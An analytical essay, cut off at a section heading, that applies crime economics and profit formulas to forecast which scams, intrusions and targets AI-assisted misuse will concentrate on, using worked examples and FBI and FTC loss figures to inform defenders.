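# Predicting where AI misuse will concentrate from attackers' costs and payoffs

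## What is being predicted, and the attacker's calculation

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to commit fraud, intrusion, harassment or another abuse. Many people who misuse AI want money, so they have to cover their costs much as a business does. They pay for tools and labour, banks recover part of the takings, middlemen keep another part, and an operation that keeps losing money eventually stops. Economists and security researchers developed this reasoning long before today's AI systems to explain why some crimes are common while others that look easy are rare. If it also holds for AI misuse, developers, banks and police could predict where misuse will concentrate and put their safeguards there first.

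Fake toll notices are an everyday case. A driver receives a text that reads "Your vehicle has an unpaid toll" and threatens late fees and legal action (R Street Institute, *Scammers are making the government harder to trust*, 2026). Scammers copy the names of real toll programmes, from SunPass in Florida to FasTrak in San Francisco, and tell people to click a link and pay the balance, according to *Top text scams of 2024* (2025) by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The FTC (2026) received 40% more reports of government imposters in 2025 than in 2024, and gave toll texts as one reason.

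To run this fraud, a scammer needs phone numbers, a way to send texts in bulk, a counterfeit payment page, and a way to turn what victims hand over into money the scammer can keep. AI can help word the texts and answer people who reply. Whether that help makes the fraud grow depends on how much of the total cost it removes.

### Where, and how much of what

"Where" might mean the victim's industry. In 2025, the ten most-reported families of ransomware (software that locks a computer system until the owner pays) hit manufacturing, healthcare and government facilities hardest among critical US sectors, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the yearly count of complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. "Where" might also mean the type of crime, such as scam texts about unpaid tolls or fake investment platforms, or the step of an attack, such as finding victims,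 getting into an account or moving the money out.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks step by step. It builds nine models of cyberattack and divides each into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect for one of the models, and AI-simulated experts supplied estimates at scale. By these estimates, AI helps most with three of the fourteen tactics: getting initial access, executing malicious code, and causing the final damage. The estimates varied a lot within each tactic, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Still, an AI developer choosing which requests to block needs this kind of forecast by tactic. Hospital managers setting a security budget need a forecast by industry, and a bank's fraud team needs one by crime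 type.

"Concentrate" is just as ambiguous. It can refer to the number of attempts, the money lost, or the AI share, meaning the fraction of attempts or losses in a category in which somebody used AI. In the FBI figures for 2025, these measures point to different crimes. Phishing and spoofing, in which criminals pose as a trusted sender, drew the most complaints but accounted for about 1% of losses. Investment fraud lost victims the most money and had the highest share of complaints that mentioned AI, about 6%. But the AI share of losses was highest in counterfeiting and intellectual-property crime, at roughly 38%, a figure based on 63 complaints. A forecaster who had named phishing would therefore have been right about volume and badly wrong about money, while one who had named investment fraud would have been right about AI share if it was measured by complaints but wrong if it was measured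 by losses.

### Becker's offender

The economic account of crime goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted 1974). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in some other activity. On this view, offenders face different costs and benefits from other people but need not have unusual motives. Becker said explicitly that he was not assuming perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation".

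In symbols, take an offender who gains Y from a crime, faces a probability *a* of conviction, and suffers a punishment worth L in money. (Becker wrote p and f for these last two.) With U as the value the offender puts on an outcome, the expected value of the crime is

a × U(Y − L) + (1 − a) × U(Y).

Raising either the chance of punishment or its severity lowers this sum, and so should reduce offending. Which matters more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. Someone who likes risk responds more to a 10% rise in the chance of conviction than to a 10% rise in the sentence. The reverse is true of someone who dislikes risk, and someone indifferent to risk responds equally to both. Becker cites work by Smigel and by Ehrlich on seven serious crimes across US states, which found that the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. He takes this as a sign that offenders on balance like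 risk.

For an offender who is indifferent to risk, U drops out and the expression simplifies to Y − a × L, the takings minus the chance of arrest times the loss it brings. The profit formula below builds on this version. If online fraudsters resemble the felons in those studies, this version will somewhat overstate how much a small chance of a long sentence deters them.

### The profit formula

Becker's Y is a single number. To see what AI might change, one has to open it up:

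**profit = N × (p × (1 − q) × k × V − c) − F − a × L**

The right-hand column below gives the symbols' values for a mass scam like the toll text. All the figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Symbol | Meaning | Mass scam |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of attempts | 100,000 |
| p | chance that an attempt works on the target | 0.1% |
| q | detection odds: the chance that a bank or other defender stops or reverses it | 0.5 |
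| k | share of the money left after cash-out | 0.6 |
| V | payoff per success, before the costs of cashing out | $2,000 |
| c | cost per attempt, in money and labour | $0.50 |
| F | setup cost, which the attacker pays once | $5,000 |
| a | chance of arrest | 0 |
| L | loss if arrested | does not matter when a is 0 |

Of the 100,000 people who get the message, 100 fall for it. Banks stop or reverse half of the payments, which leaves 50 payments of $2,000, or $100,000. Turning that into money the scammer can keep costs 40% of it, which leaves $60,000, or $0.60 per message sent. The messages cost $0.50 each, or $50,000, and the setup costs another $5,000, so the profit is $5,000.

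A $5,000 profit is a thin margin on a six-figure theft. With 91 victims instead of 100, the scammer loses money. A 1% chance of an arrest that costs the scammer $500,000 would also wipe out the profit. Becker's test further requires the scam to pay better than other uses of the same time. If it takes two months of one person's time, and that person could earn $3,000 a month elsewhere, a $5,000 profit isn't enough, unless c and F already include a wage.

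The formula's closest precedent is an equation in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) for an internet attacker's expected gain. It multiplies each attacked user's chance of succumbing by the gain from that user, adds up the results, multiplies the sum by the chance that the service provider fails to stop the fraud, and subtracts the total cost of reaching the users. The version here replaces the sum with N × p × V, which gives the same result as long as V is the average gain over people who fall for the scam, not over everyone who receives it. It also splits the original gain into V and k, and the original cost into c and F.

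Many people choose terrible passwords, and most of them come to no harm. Florêncio and Herley used the equation to explain why. They argued that an attacker who targets a crowd gets the average return for the average cost. A dog's name may open somebody's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the accounts would yield, and the attacker can't tell beforehand which owners are worth targeting. Other people's caution therefore protects careless users by lowering the attacker's average return.

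Setup cost and cost per attempt need separate symbols because they behave differently as an attack grows. Florêncio and Herley give the example of a spammer who might reach 350 million people for $100 but could not reach 3.5 million for $1. Herley argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that no attack is really free, because criminals would aim a free attack at every target all the time, and spam would overwhelm all other traffic. Herley counts the work of finding victims and of cashing out among the costs, and thinks cost is what limits attackers most.

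Cash-out needs its own term because a thief who gets into an account still has to get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore recruit money mules, people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible route, often without knowing they are part of a fraud. A mule can be used once or twice before transactions start to bounce. Herley concludes that mule recruitment, rather than password theft, limits the business, and that this is why stolen bank credentials reportedly sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

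Detection odds are hard to estimate, but there is some evidence on their range. In 2025 an FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds acted in 3,900 cases and froze 58% of the $1.16 billion that thieves had tried to take. With a detection chance of 0.58 instead of 0.5, the invented scam's $5,000 profit becomes a $4,600 loss. But those cases are a tiny and probably favourable selection from about a million complaints, and the frozen $679 million equals only about 3% of all losses reported that year. In the notation of *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack stops being profitable once the chance of a successful defence exceeds 1 minus cost over benefit. For the mass scam, which costs $0.55 per message including setup and brings in $1.20 per message before detection, that threshold is about 54%.

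As it stands, the formula puts no limit on how many messages an attacker should send. If N grows tenfold and everything else stays fixed, profit rises from $5,000 to $95,000. In practice, attacks on millions of people are conspicuous, as Herley notes, and they attract both defenders and imitators. Rivals then reach the same victims first. To be realistic, the calculation has to let p, q and V worsen as N grows.

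The calculation also covers only attackers who want money. Florêncio and Herley explicitly left out revenge, jealousy, curiosity and fame as motives. An ex-partner who makes fake nude images, for example, is not weighing V against c.

### Profit is not harm

Recent AI risk models use some of the same quantities to estimate harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines the expected harm from a type of attack as volume times chance of success times harm per success, and takes the difference between that product with and without AI. Murray and colleagues likewise multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. These models have no term for the attacker's costs. They take the volume of attacks as an input, whereas the profit formula is meant to explain it.

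That matters because the experts were least sure about volume. In the exercise by Murray and colleagues, estimates of AI's effect on quantities, such as the number of attackers and of attempts, varied far more than estimates of its effect on the chance of success. This is surely partly because a probability can't go above 1, while a count has no upper limit. Even so, if costs and payoffs can narrow the estimates of volume, they would reduce the largest uncertainty in the harm models.

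Crimes can also rank differently by harm than by profit, because a crime with a low profit margin can still do a lot of damage. In the invented scam, victims lose $100,000 after reversals and the scammer makes a $5,000 profit, so victims lose $20 for every dollar of profit.

### What a fair test needs

The formula has nine adjustable symbols, so anyone can make it fit what has already happened. A fair test therefore starts with a prediction from costs and payoffs alone. If someone takes V for investment fraud from the FBI complaints, where the average loss in 2025 was about $118,500, and then says the model predicts large losses from investment fraud, they have assumed the outcome they claim to predict. The claim that AI will spread first where labour costs take up most of the revenue meets this standard, provided that the figures for labour costs come from somewhere other than the record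 of AI misuse.

The test also needs an independent measure of outcomes, and the available ones are poor. A 2021 study by K. B. Anderson, which the FTC cites, found that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints service. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) compares a record $15.9 billion in reported scam losses with estimates of more than $500 billion a year. Underreporting on that scale distorts comparisons between crimes because it is uneven. The FBI warns that its ransomware total is artificially low, because some victims report no loss figure and the total normally leaves out lost business and repairs. The share of crimes that involve AI is even harder to measure, since victims may not know that a chatbot wrote the messages.

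Finally, a model has to beat the persistence baseline, which needs no theory and assumes that next year's abuse will be distributed as last year's was. This baseline can be hard to beat. Investment fraud made up about 37% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 41% in 2025, so using the 2024 share as the forecast for 2025 would have missed by at most two percentage points. Predicting that investment fraud will remain the largest category therefore doesn't show that a model improves on the baseline.

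The baseline fails when a crime's share of losses changes. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to divert a payment, fell from about 24% of losses in 2023 to 17% in 2024. Losses to people posing as government officials nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while total losses rose by 26%. An economic model could have outperformed the baseline in these cases if someone had written down beforehand which cost or payoff was about to change.

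## What the economic models predict

Models of how online criminals choose their victims and methods yield five predictions about what happens when AI lowers an attacker's costs:

1. Criminals adopt AI first where labour takes up most of the revenue.
2. The largest losses stay where payoffs are high and cash-out is easy.
3. Cheaper attacks reach smaller and more obscure targets.
4. Growth stops at whichever step AI does not make cheaper.
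5. Attackers whom a safeguard blocks partly move to the next-best target.

None of these relies on data about AI misuse, so such data can count for or against them.

### Scalable and targeted attacks

A scalable attack, such as spam, has a total cost that hardly grows with the number of targets. A targeted attack, such as breaking into a company director's account by studying the director's colleagues and habits, needs separate effort for each target. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) uses this difference to explain why most internet users escape harm. In the profit formula, a scalable attacker pays mostly F, the setup cost, while a targeted attacker pays mostly c, the cost per attempt.

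Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they have to take far more from each. Suppose $10,000 buys either a million emails or 100 targeted attempts. If the emails bring in 2 cents each, or $20,000 in all, a targeted attempt must bring in $200 on average to match that, 10,000 times as much as an email. Targeting only works if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can identify them. Wealth is concentrated enough for this. Herley notes that fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth. But a targeted attacker then has little reason to attack anyone else, so most people never experience most attacks, however careless they are.

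AI matters here because much of the work on each target is reading, writing and talking. If a language model cuts the cost of a targeted attempt from $100 to $10, the same $10,000 pays for 1,000 attempts, and each has to bring in only $20. People with ordinary savings then start to be worth targeting individually.

### Choosing whom to attack

An attacker who can't afford to try everyone has to guess who will pay. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), treated this as a sorting problem, much like a doctor's problem of deciding whom to operate on. A share d of the population consists of viable targets, each of whom brings the attacker a net gain of G. An attempt on anybody else loses its cost, C. Attacking everyone therefore brings in d × G − (1 − d) × C per person, which is positive only if

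**d > C/(G + C).**

If one person in a hundred is viable, for example, a success has to net 99 times the cost of an attempt.

Herley's C is c in the profit formula. G is the attacker's gain from a viable target after subtracting the cost of the attempt, so G + C is the gross takings. Herley counts a theft as a failure if the attacker can't move the money irreversibly out of the account, so the density d corresponds to p × (1 − q), and the gross takings correspond to k × V. In the toll-text scam, 0.05% of recipients are viable and each yields $1,200, against a cost of $0.50 per message. The threshold is $0.50/$1,200, or about 0.042%, so texting everyone makes a small profit before the setup cost.

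Where density falls below the threshold, the attacker has to be selective. Herley imagines an attacker who scores each person on whatever is visible, such as address, employer or type of account, and attacks everyone above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more of the viable targets (the true-positive rate, tp) but also more of the others (the false-positive rate, fp). The return per person in the population is

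d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C.

Profit peaks where lowering the cut-off a little further would add as much in wasted attempts as in new victims. At that point, the slope of the curve that plots tp against fp equals

**((1 − d)/d) × (C/G).**

A steep slope means a choosy attacker, because only the top of the list contains enough viable targets to pay for the wasted attempts.

Herley gives the example of an attacker who, given one viable and one non-viable person, ranks the viable one higher 90% of the time, and whose gain is nine times the cost of an attempt. If one person in ten is viable, the best slope is 1 and the attacker goes after 81.8% of viable targets. If only one in a hundred is viable, the slope rises to 11 and the attacker goes after about 34% of them. A tenfold fall in density therefore cuts the number of victims about 24-fold. More of the viable targets escape because they are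 too hard to tell apart from people who would waste the attacker's time, not because they are more careful.

AI could change this calculation by making attempts cheaper or by improving the sorting. The table compares these two effects for a population in which one person in a hundred is viable.

| Case | People attacked | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Herley's example: 90% accuracy, gain nine times cost | 1.6% | 0.34% |
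| Cost cut tenfold, accuracy unchanged | 17.5% | 0.80% |
| Cost unchanged, accuracy raised to 99% | 1.7% | 0.82% |

Only the top row is Herley's, and the other two are new calculations with the same formula. They use the assumption in Herley's example that the scores of viable and non-viable people follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The centres of the curves are 1.81 apart for 90% accuracy and 3.29 apart for 99%. The middle row also holds the net gain fixed. If the gross takings stay fixed instead, the net gain rises slightly as the cost falls, and the figures become 18.9% and 0.82%.

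Cheaper attempts lead to nearly eleven times as many attacks but only about 2.4 times as many victims, because the attacker was already trying the best prospects. Better sorting of prospects leads to about the same number of victims as cheaper attempts do, but with hardly any increase in attacks. A defender who tracks the number of attempts would see a surge in the first case and little change in the second, although the harm is almost the same.

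Herley doubted that attackers could sort targets this well when viable ones are rare. Training an accurate classifier requires examples of victims, perhaps hundreds, and an attacker who can't find victims has no examples. Rival criminals have no reason to share theirs. A language model might help with this problem because it already has general knowledge about people that an attacker would otherwise have to learn from past victims. The economic models don't establish whether it would help enough.

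Cheap attempts also help attackers who have little money. Herley considers an attacker who pays $20 per attempt and finds a victim once in a thousand attempts. With a $10,000 budget, this attacker has about a 60% chance of going broke before the first success, even if the attack is profitable on average. At $2 per attempt and the same success rate, the budget covers 5,000 attempts and that chance falls below 1%.

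"Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" by Herley uses the same reasoning to answer its question. In a catalogue of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the funds, although the country's name makes most readers suspicious. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence. A ridiculous story drives away the people who would have backed out later and leaves the scammer with the most gullible. If a chatbot handles the correspondence, replies from sceptics take up little of the scammer's time, so the scammer can use a more believable story. More plausible scam emails would therefore be one sign that AI has lowered C, though they could have other causes.

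### Labour-heavy crimes adopt AI first

The prediction about adoption follows from comparing the toll-text scam with one that has the same success rate, detection odds and cash-out share, but takes $200,000 from each victim and costs $5 per attempt. In both, AI cuts the cost per attempt tenfold.

| Per attempt | Toll-text scam | High-payoff scam |
|---|---|---|
| Takings after detection and cash-out | $0.60 | $60 |
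| Cost before AI | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| Cost with AI | $0.05 | $0.50 |
| Margin before AI | $0.10 | $55.00 |
| Margin with AI | $0.55 | $59.50 |

Over 100,000 messages, the toll-text scammer's profit after the $5,000 setup cost rises tenfold, from $5,000 to $50,000, while the high-payoff scammer's margin rises by only 8%. The same proportional saving has such different effects because costs had been 83% of revenue in the toll-text scam and only 8% in the high-payoff scam.

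In dollars, however, the high-payoff scammer saves more per attempt, $4.50 against the toll-text scammer's $0.45, and a rational criminal in either business would take the saving. The argument therefore applies only to businesses of similar revenue. For each dollar of takings, AI saves the toll-text scammer 75 cents and the high-payoff scammer 7.5 cents. If adopting AI takes some fixed outlay or effort, the more labour-heavy of two businesses with similar revenue recovers it sooner.

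Competition also pushes low-margin scammers to adopt AI. Once some toll-text scammers use it, they can accept lower takings per message than their rivals, who have only a 10-cent margin to lose. A high-payoff scammer can ignore AI for much longer. Some crimes don't exist yet because they would lose money. If the toll texts had cost $0.70 each, scammers would have lost 10 cents per message and soon stopped, but a tenfold cost cut would have turned that loss into a gain of 53 cents. The biggest changes may therefore come in crimes that are rare today, for which percentage growth rates are a poor measure of change.

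The models' prediction applies only where AI lowers the attacker's costs. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) point out in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that most cybercrime already runs on reused scripts, templates and other material, and that AI may cost more than these mature tools. A criminal who can copy a working phishing page for free saves nothing by having a model write one. The prediction therefore covers crimes that still require human labor, such as scams in which someone answers victims' messages for weeks.

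### The largest losses stay where the payoffs are

The same two scams show why AI need not change which crimes cost victims most. After AI cuts the attacker's costs, the high-payoff scam still earns its operator 108 times as much per attempt. After reversals, victims lose $1 per attempt in the toll-text scam and $100 in the high-payoff one, with or without AI, because these losses don't depend on the attacker's costs. AI can raise total losses only by increasing the number of attempts, their success rate or the amount taken from each victim.

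For the toll-text scam to cause larger total losses, its operators would have to make more than 100 times as many attempts. That could happen, since criminals make more attempts when each one costs less. The prediction therefore assumes that something else limits the number of attempts, such as a shortage of money mules or of people left to fool.

This prediction differs from the persistence baseline only when a payoff or a cash-out route changes. Suppose a new payment method lets scammers keep 90% of what they steal instead of 60%. Their takings would rise by half even without AI, and the model would predict that losses shift towards crimes where scammers can use this method.

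### Smaller and more obscure targets

Herley's selection model implies that cost cuts matter most where viable targets are scarcest. In the example with one viable person in a hundred, if viable people are divided into 20 equal groups that each fall for a different attack, each attack works on only one person in 2,000. Herley calculates that this variety reduces the share of viable people reached by the attacker's best strategy from 34% to just under 2%, even though everyone is as vulnerable as before. If the cost per attempt then falls tenfold and the gain stays the same, the formula gives about 21%. This is an elevenfold increase in victims, compared with a 2.4-fold increase from the same cost cut when a single attack works on all viable people.

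That calculation leaves out the cost of developing 20 different attacks. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put this cost at the centre. They study criminals who exploit flaws in software, and offer what they call a toy model:

**value = profit per exploit × number of users affected − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.**

In the profit formula, the last term is part of the setup cost F, and the number affected is N × p. Criminals concentrate on popular software because F doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of users. Carlini and colleagues compare a program with 10,000 users and one with 10 million. A working attack on the smaller program is probably much cheaper to develop, but not 1,000 times cheaper.

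In a hypothetical example, each affected user is worth $1 to an attacker, and an exploit costs $1 million for a popular program with 10 million users and $50,000 for an obscure one with 10,000. Attacking the popular program yields a profit of $9 million, while attacking the obscure one loses $40,000, so the obscure program's users are safe even though its security is far worse. If AI cuts both development costs by 90%, the profit on the popular program rises by 10%, to $9.9 million, and the obscure program becomes worth attacking, at a profit of $5,000. That profit hardly matters to a criminal, but there are a great many obscure programs, and a model that can search one for simple flaws can also search the others.

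Carlini and colleagues make a similar argument about what attackers do after a break-in. Ransomware attackers make the same threat to every victim, because almost everyone wants their data back. For any particular person, something else on the computer may be worth more, such as evidence of an affair. Finding it used to require a human reader, which was far too expensive for ordinary victims. A language model could read everything and tailor the demand. The researchers tried this on a public archive of company emails. In the formula, tailoring raises V, and a low c makes it affordable. Attackers have tended to either put great effort into one valuable target or use the same crude attack on millions. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to let them tailor attacks on that larger scale.

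They also argue that AI's unreliability matters less to criminals than to most businesses. If a tenth of the attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value. This seems right for attempts that cost little and leave no trace, but less convincing for extortion, where a botched message can alert a victim who would otherwise have paid, or for break-ins, where a clumsy attempt can expose the whole operation. Such errors would also raise q in the profit formula for the other attempts.

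The case for expecting more attacks on obscure software could also weaken as models improve. Carlini and colleagues wrote when models still trailed expert humans at finding flaws, so they expected AI to help mainly with poorly defended programs. Models that can also break popular software give criminals less reason to bother with obscure programs, at least until the makers of popular software have used the same models to find and fix the flaws. It is therefore safer to predict that attackers will reach more small targets than to predict that they will abandon large ones.

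### The steps that stay expensive

A criminal business needs every one of its steps to work. Suppose the toll-text scammer's mules can handle only 50 payments a month, which is what the scam already produces. Cutting the cost per message to $0.05 still raises profit to $50,000, but sending ten times as many messages brings in no more money, because nobody can move the extra payments.

*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) turns this shortage into a general rule. He and Loh work on fraud prevention at Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing and payments company. According to their "Fraudster's Trilemma", an organised gang can't have large scale, low cost and dispersed cash-out at once. Fake accounts and scripts get cheaper per unit as a gang grows, but cash-out doesn't, because each merchant account needs its own identity check and each mule has to be recruited and managed separately.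 Suitable people are scarce, so the price of recruiting them may even rise with demand. Gangs that resell goods meet similar limits, since few shops sell things like gift cards in bulk without asking questions. A gang that wants to be both large and cheap to run therefore has to cash out through a few channels, which makes it easier to catch.

He and Loh report two frauds that fit this pattern. In one, fraudsters used promotional codes on thousands of fake accounts to pay for trips, many of them fictitious, with a few hundred colluding drivers. In the other, fraudsters loaded money from stolen credit cards onto fake accounts and spent it at fewer than ten colluding merchants. The concentration was strong enough to help identify fraudsters. About 16% of the people who used a promotional code on a sample day were fraudsters, but among those whose trips converged on suspicious drivers, the share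 was 91%. However, two cases from one company can't establish a general rule, and a method that looks for convergence will tend to miss gangs that spread their money out.

If cash-out is scarce, the money launderers who control it may collect most of the gains from AI, because scammers with cheaper messages would bid against each other for the same mules. In the toll-text scam, cash-out takes 40% of the money. If bidding raised that share to 85%, the scammer's profit would fall back to $5,000 despite the cheaper messages.

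He and Loh state that the trilemma weakens where criminals can avoid identity checks, such as through cryptocurrency exchanges with lax controls or automated resale of digital goods. AI could weaken it too, because recruiting mules is partly persuasion, which chatbots can do, and forged documents may get accounts past an identity check. The prediction that growth stops at the step AI doesn't make cheaper is almost true by definition once that step is named. Naming the step in advance is the part that could prove wrong, and cash-out is the leading candidate.

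Other steps can hold a crime back as well. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, compare online criminals to founders of technology start-ups. As Hughes and colleagues restate it, their account has six stages:

- preconditions that make the crime possible
- barriers to entry, such as skill or equipment
- ways to scale up after the first experiments
- bottlenecks that limit scaling
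- defenders who are absent or ineffective
- saturation, which sets a limit on growth.

Criminal start-ups also lack outside investors, so they have to pay for new tools from their own profits. Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog, says they have "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". This lack of capital should slow their adoption of AI systems that need a large upfront investment.

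AI most obviously lowers the barriers to entry and opens ways to scale up. A crime that is rare because it takes skill should therefore grow quickly, while one that is already easy to start but hard to cash out should not. Hughes and colleagues add that many criminal businesses struggle with "boring" logistical work such as administration, cashing out and managing customers. AI does some of this kind of office work for legitimate firms, so today's bottlenecks may not last. The six stages are a checklist and can't be used to calculate numbers. They are better than the profit formula at showing the order in which obstacles appear, which matters because removing an early obstacle accomplishes little if the next is just as hard.

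### When there are too many attackers

A more exact theory of saturation comes from the economics of fishing. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishers to trawlers on an open sea. The money that people can be tricked out of is limited and takes time to replenish, and it shrinks further as victims become more careful. No phisher can keep others out, so newcomers join as long as the average takings per hour exceed the cost of an hour, which is mostly what they could earn elsewhere. Entry stops once they have driven the average down to that cost. Total takings then equal total costs, and the typical phisher earns no more than in another available job.

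Cheaper phishing can increase phishers' effort while reducing the total they steal. Suppose average takings per hour are $40 minus $1 for every thousand hours that all phishers together put in, and phishers keep adding hours until those takings fall to the cost of an hour. If an hour costs $10, they put in 30,000 hours and steal $300,000. If automation cuts the cost to $5, they put in 35,000 hours and steal $175,000. The total falls because the phishers are overfishing, which means each extra hour reduces the others' takings by more than it brings in.

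This result depends on where the cost starts. In the same example, a fall from $30 to $20 per hour doubles the effort from 10,000 to 20,000 hours and raises the total stolen from $300,000 to $400,000. The total peaks at $20, and only cuts below that reduce it. Herley and Florêncio believed that phishing had already passed its peak, citing the growing volume of phishing emails and a 2007 remark by PayPal's chief security officer that phishing wasn't among the company's five largest threats of loss. But the model predicts rising volume on either side of the peak, so the growth in emails can't show which side phishing was on, and the remark concerns only one company.

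The theory also describes a settled state that takes time to reach. Phishers who automate before their rivals profit until the others catch up. Herley and Florêncio compare them to English privateers who plundered Spanish and French ships from 1625 to 1630. Danger and poor information about the cargoes kept competitors away at first, but within four years newcomers had competed away the excess profits. Early criminal users of AI might also profit until competitors catch up. In the long run, automation makes phishing a low-skill activity, and Herley told Dark Reading that "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs" (*Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*).

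The effect of AI depends largely on whether it only helps criminals pursue the same victims or also lets them reach new ones. A model that writes fluent messages in a language few scammers speak enlarges the pool of potential victims, so total losses can rise even if the old pool is overexploited. Attacks on obscure software that nobody targeted before can have the same effect. Saturation should therefore limit AI-assisted versions of old mass scams sooner than crimes that have had few attackers so far.

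### Blocked attackers and their next-best target

Defenders can also make a crime unprofitable by stopping enough attempts. The threshold from *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* comes from comparing the cost of an attempt, c, with its expected benefit, b × (1 − q), where b is the benefit of a success. The attempt stops being worthwhile when

**q > 1 − c/b.**

If an attempt costs a fifth of what a success brings in, defenders have to stop more than 80% of attempts to make attacks unprofitable. If AI then cuts the cost tenfold, they have to stop more than 98%. For the toll-text scam, cutting the cost per message to $0.05 raises the threshold from about 54% to about 92%. Banks that stopped 58% of the payments would have made the original scam unprofitable, but the cheaper version would still make a profit of about $40,000.

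This threshold applies to one kind of attack when the only alternative is not to attack, but most criminals have other options. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, considers an attacker who compares many defenders and picks the one with the most attractive combination of weak security and valuable assets. A company that improves its security then protects itself partly by diverting the attacker to another target. Bono suspects that companies spend too much on this kind of protection and too little on sharing information about attacks, which helps everyone. Bono acknowledges that the argument about many defenders is an extension of the formal model, which has only one.

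A fraudster who can make $5,000 a month from fake toll notices, $3,500 from fake parcel notices, or $3,000 from legal work will choose the toll scam. If phone companies block most toll texts and reduce that income to $1,000, the fraudster will switch to parcel notices, losing $1,500 a month and harming a different group of victims. If the parcel scam pays only $2,500, the fraudster will take the legal job instead. Because fraudsters differ in their skills and alternatives, the models predict partial displacement, with some switching scams and others quitting.

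The harm a safeguard prevents thus depends on how much better the attacker's best option is than the next one. AI may narrow that gap. If a model can rewrite the messages, translate them and build a new payment page in an afternoon, switching to another scam takes less work, and more of the blocked attackers should switch. The same reasoning applies to tools. Refusing a criminal's request prevents little harm if another model is almost as good, but much more if the criminal would otherwise have to hire people.

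### Where the models disagree

Carlini and colleagues expect cheaper attacks to create profitable new crimes, whereas in Herley and Florêncio's model cheaper phishing eventually reduces the total stolen. The conflict comes mostly from what each model leaves out. The toy model has a single attacker with no competitors, and the fishing model has a single pool of victims that every attacker already knows about. Both could be right at different times, since early attackers may profit from new targets until others arrive. Data on attempts and losses could show which model fits. If attempts increase while losses per attempt fall steeply, attackers are saturating the pool of victims, but if losses per attempt stay steady, they are probably finding new victims or getting better at persuading the old ones.

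The models of defence differ even more. Lohn (2026) finds that small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset exponential growth in the number of independent attacks. Layered safeguards illustrate why. If one safeguard stops 80% of attempts and a second, unrelated one stops 80% of the rest, together they stop 96%. A third brings the total to 99.2%, so if the threshold rises from 80% to 98%, defenders can meet it by adding two ordinary safeguards instead of building a nearly perfect one.

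That only holds if the safeguards fail independently, and Bono's model gives a reason to doubt that they do. In it, the attacker's AI both strengthens the attack and weakens the defence. For example, an attack might succeed 20% of the time when neither side uses AI, and about 5% of the time when only the defender does. If the attacker's AI then doubles the strength of the attack, the success rate rises to about 9% under Bono's equation. If it also halves the effectiveness of the defender's AI, the rate rises to about 14%. Defenders then can't fix the odds of detection, because attackers work to lower them. A trick that fools one AI-based filter may well fool the next, in which case three layers give little more protection than one.

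Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, also expect AI to favour attackers in the short term, partly for economic reasons, although they think coordinated defence could eventually reverse this. None of these models settles whether AI will favour attackers, because that depends on how independent real safeguards are and how fast attackers adapt. But Lohn's result shows that defence spending need not rise tenfold when attackers' costs fall tenfold.

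Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence that an attack has become economical. Carlini and colleagues built working demonstrations and estimated what they cost to run. Hughes and colleagues consider such laboratory work a poor guide to what criminals will adopt, because well-funded experts can do things that a small gang can't, and because a feasible attack may not improve on the gang's existing business. The profit formula supports Hughes and colleagues here, since a demonstration can show that c or F has fallen but reveals little about k and nothing about whether an older method is cheaper still.

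Two of the five predictions are in tension: that cheaper attacks will reach smaller targets, and that growth will stop at the expensive steps. This tension doesn't show in the formula, which treats cash-out as a fixed share of the takings. If moving a payment costs at least $100 regardless of its size, nobody with less than $100 to steal is worth attacking, even if AI makes the attempt itself free. The smallest targets that AI brings within reach would then be people whose money criminals can take without a mule, for example by charging a stolen card or collecting cryptocurrency directly.

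## Records from inside spam and ransomware businesses

Criminals don't publish accounts, so outsiders usually have to guess at the terms of the profit formula. Researchers measured them for a few spam businesses by hijacking part of a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely), buying goods from the shops that spam advertised, and reading the shops' leaked databases. These records date from 2007 to 2010 and don't involve AI, but spammers had by then cut the cost of reaching a target almost to nothing, as AI may now do for other kinds of criminal work. The records show what limited spammers after that and where the money ended up. They are therefore a fair test of the predictions that growth stops at the steps that stay expensive and that the largest losses stay where payoffs are high and cash-out is easy. Ransomware offers a more recent test of both.

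### Twenty-eight sales

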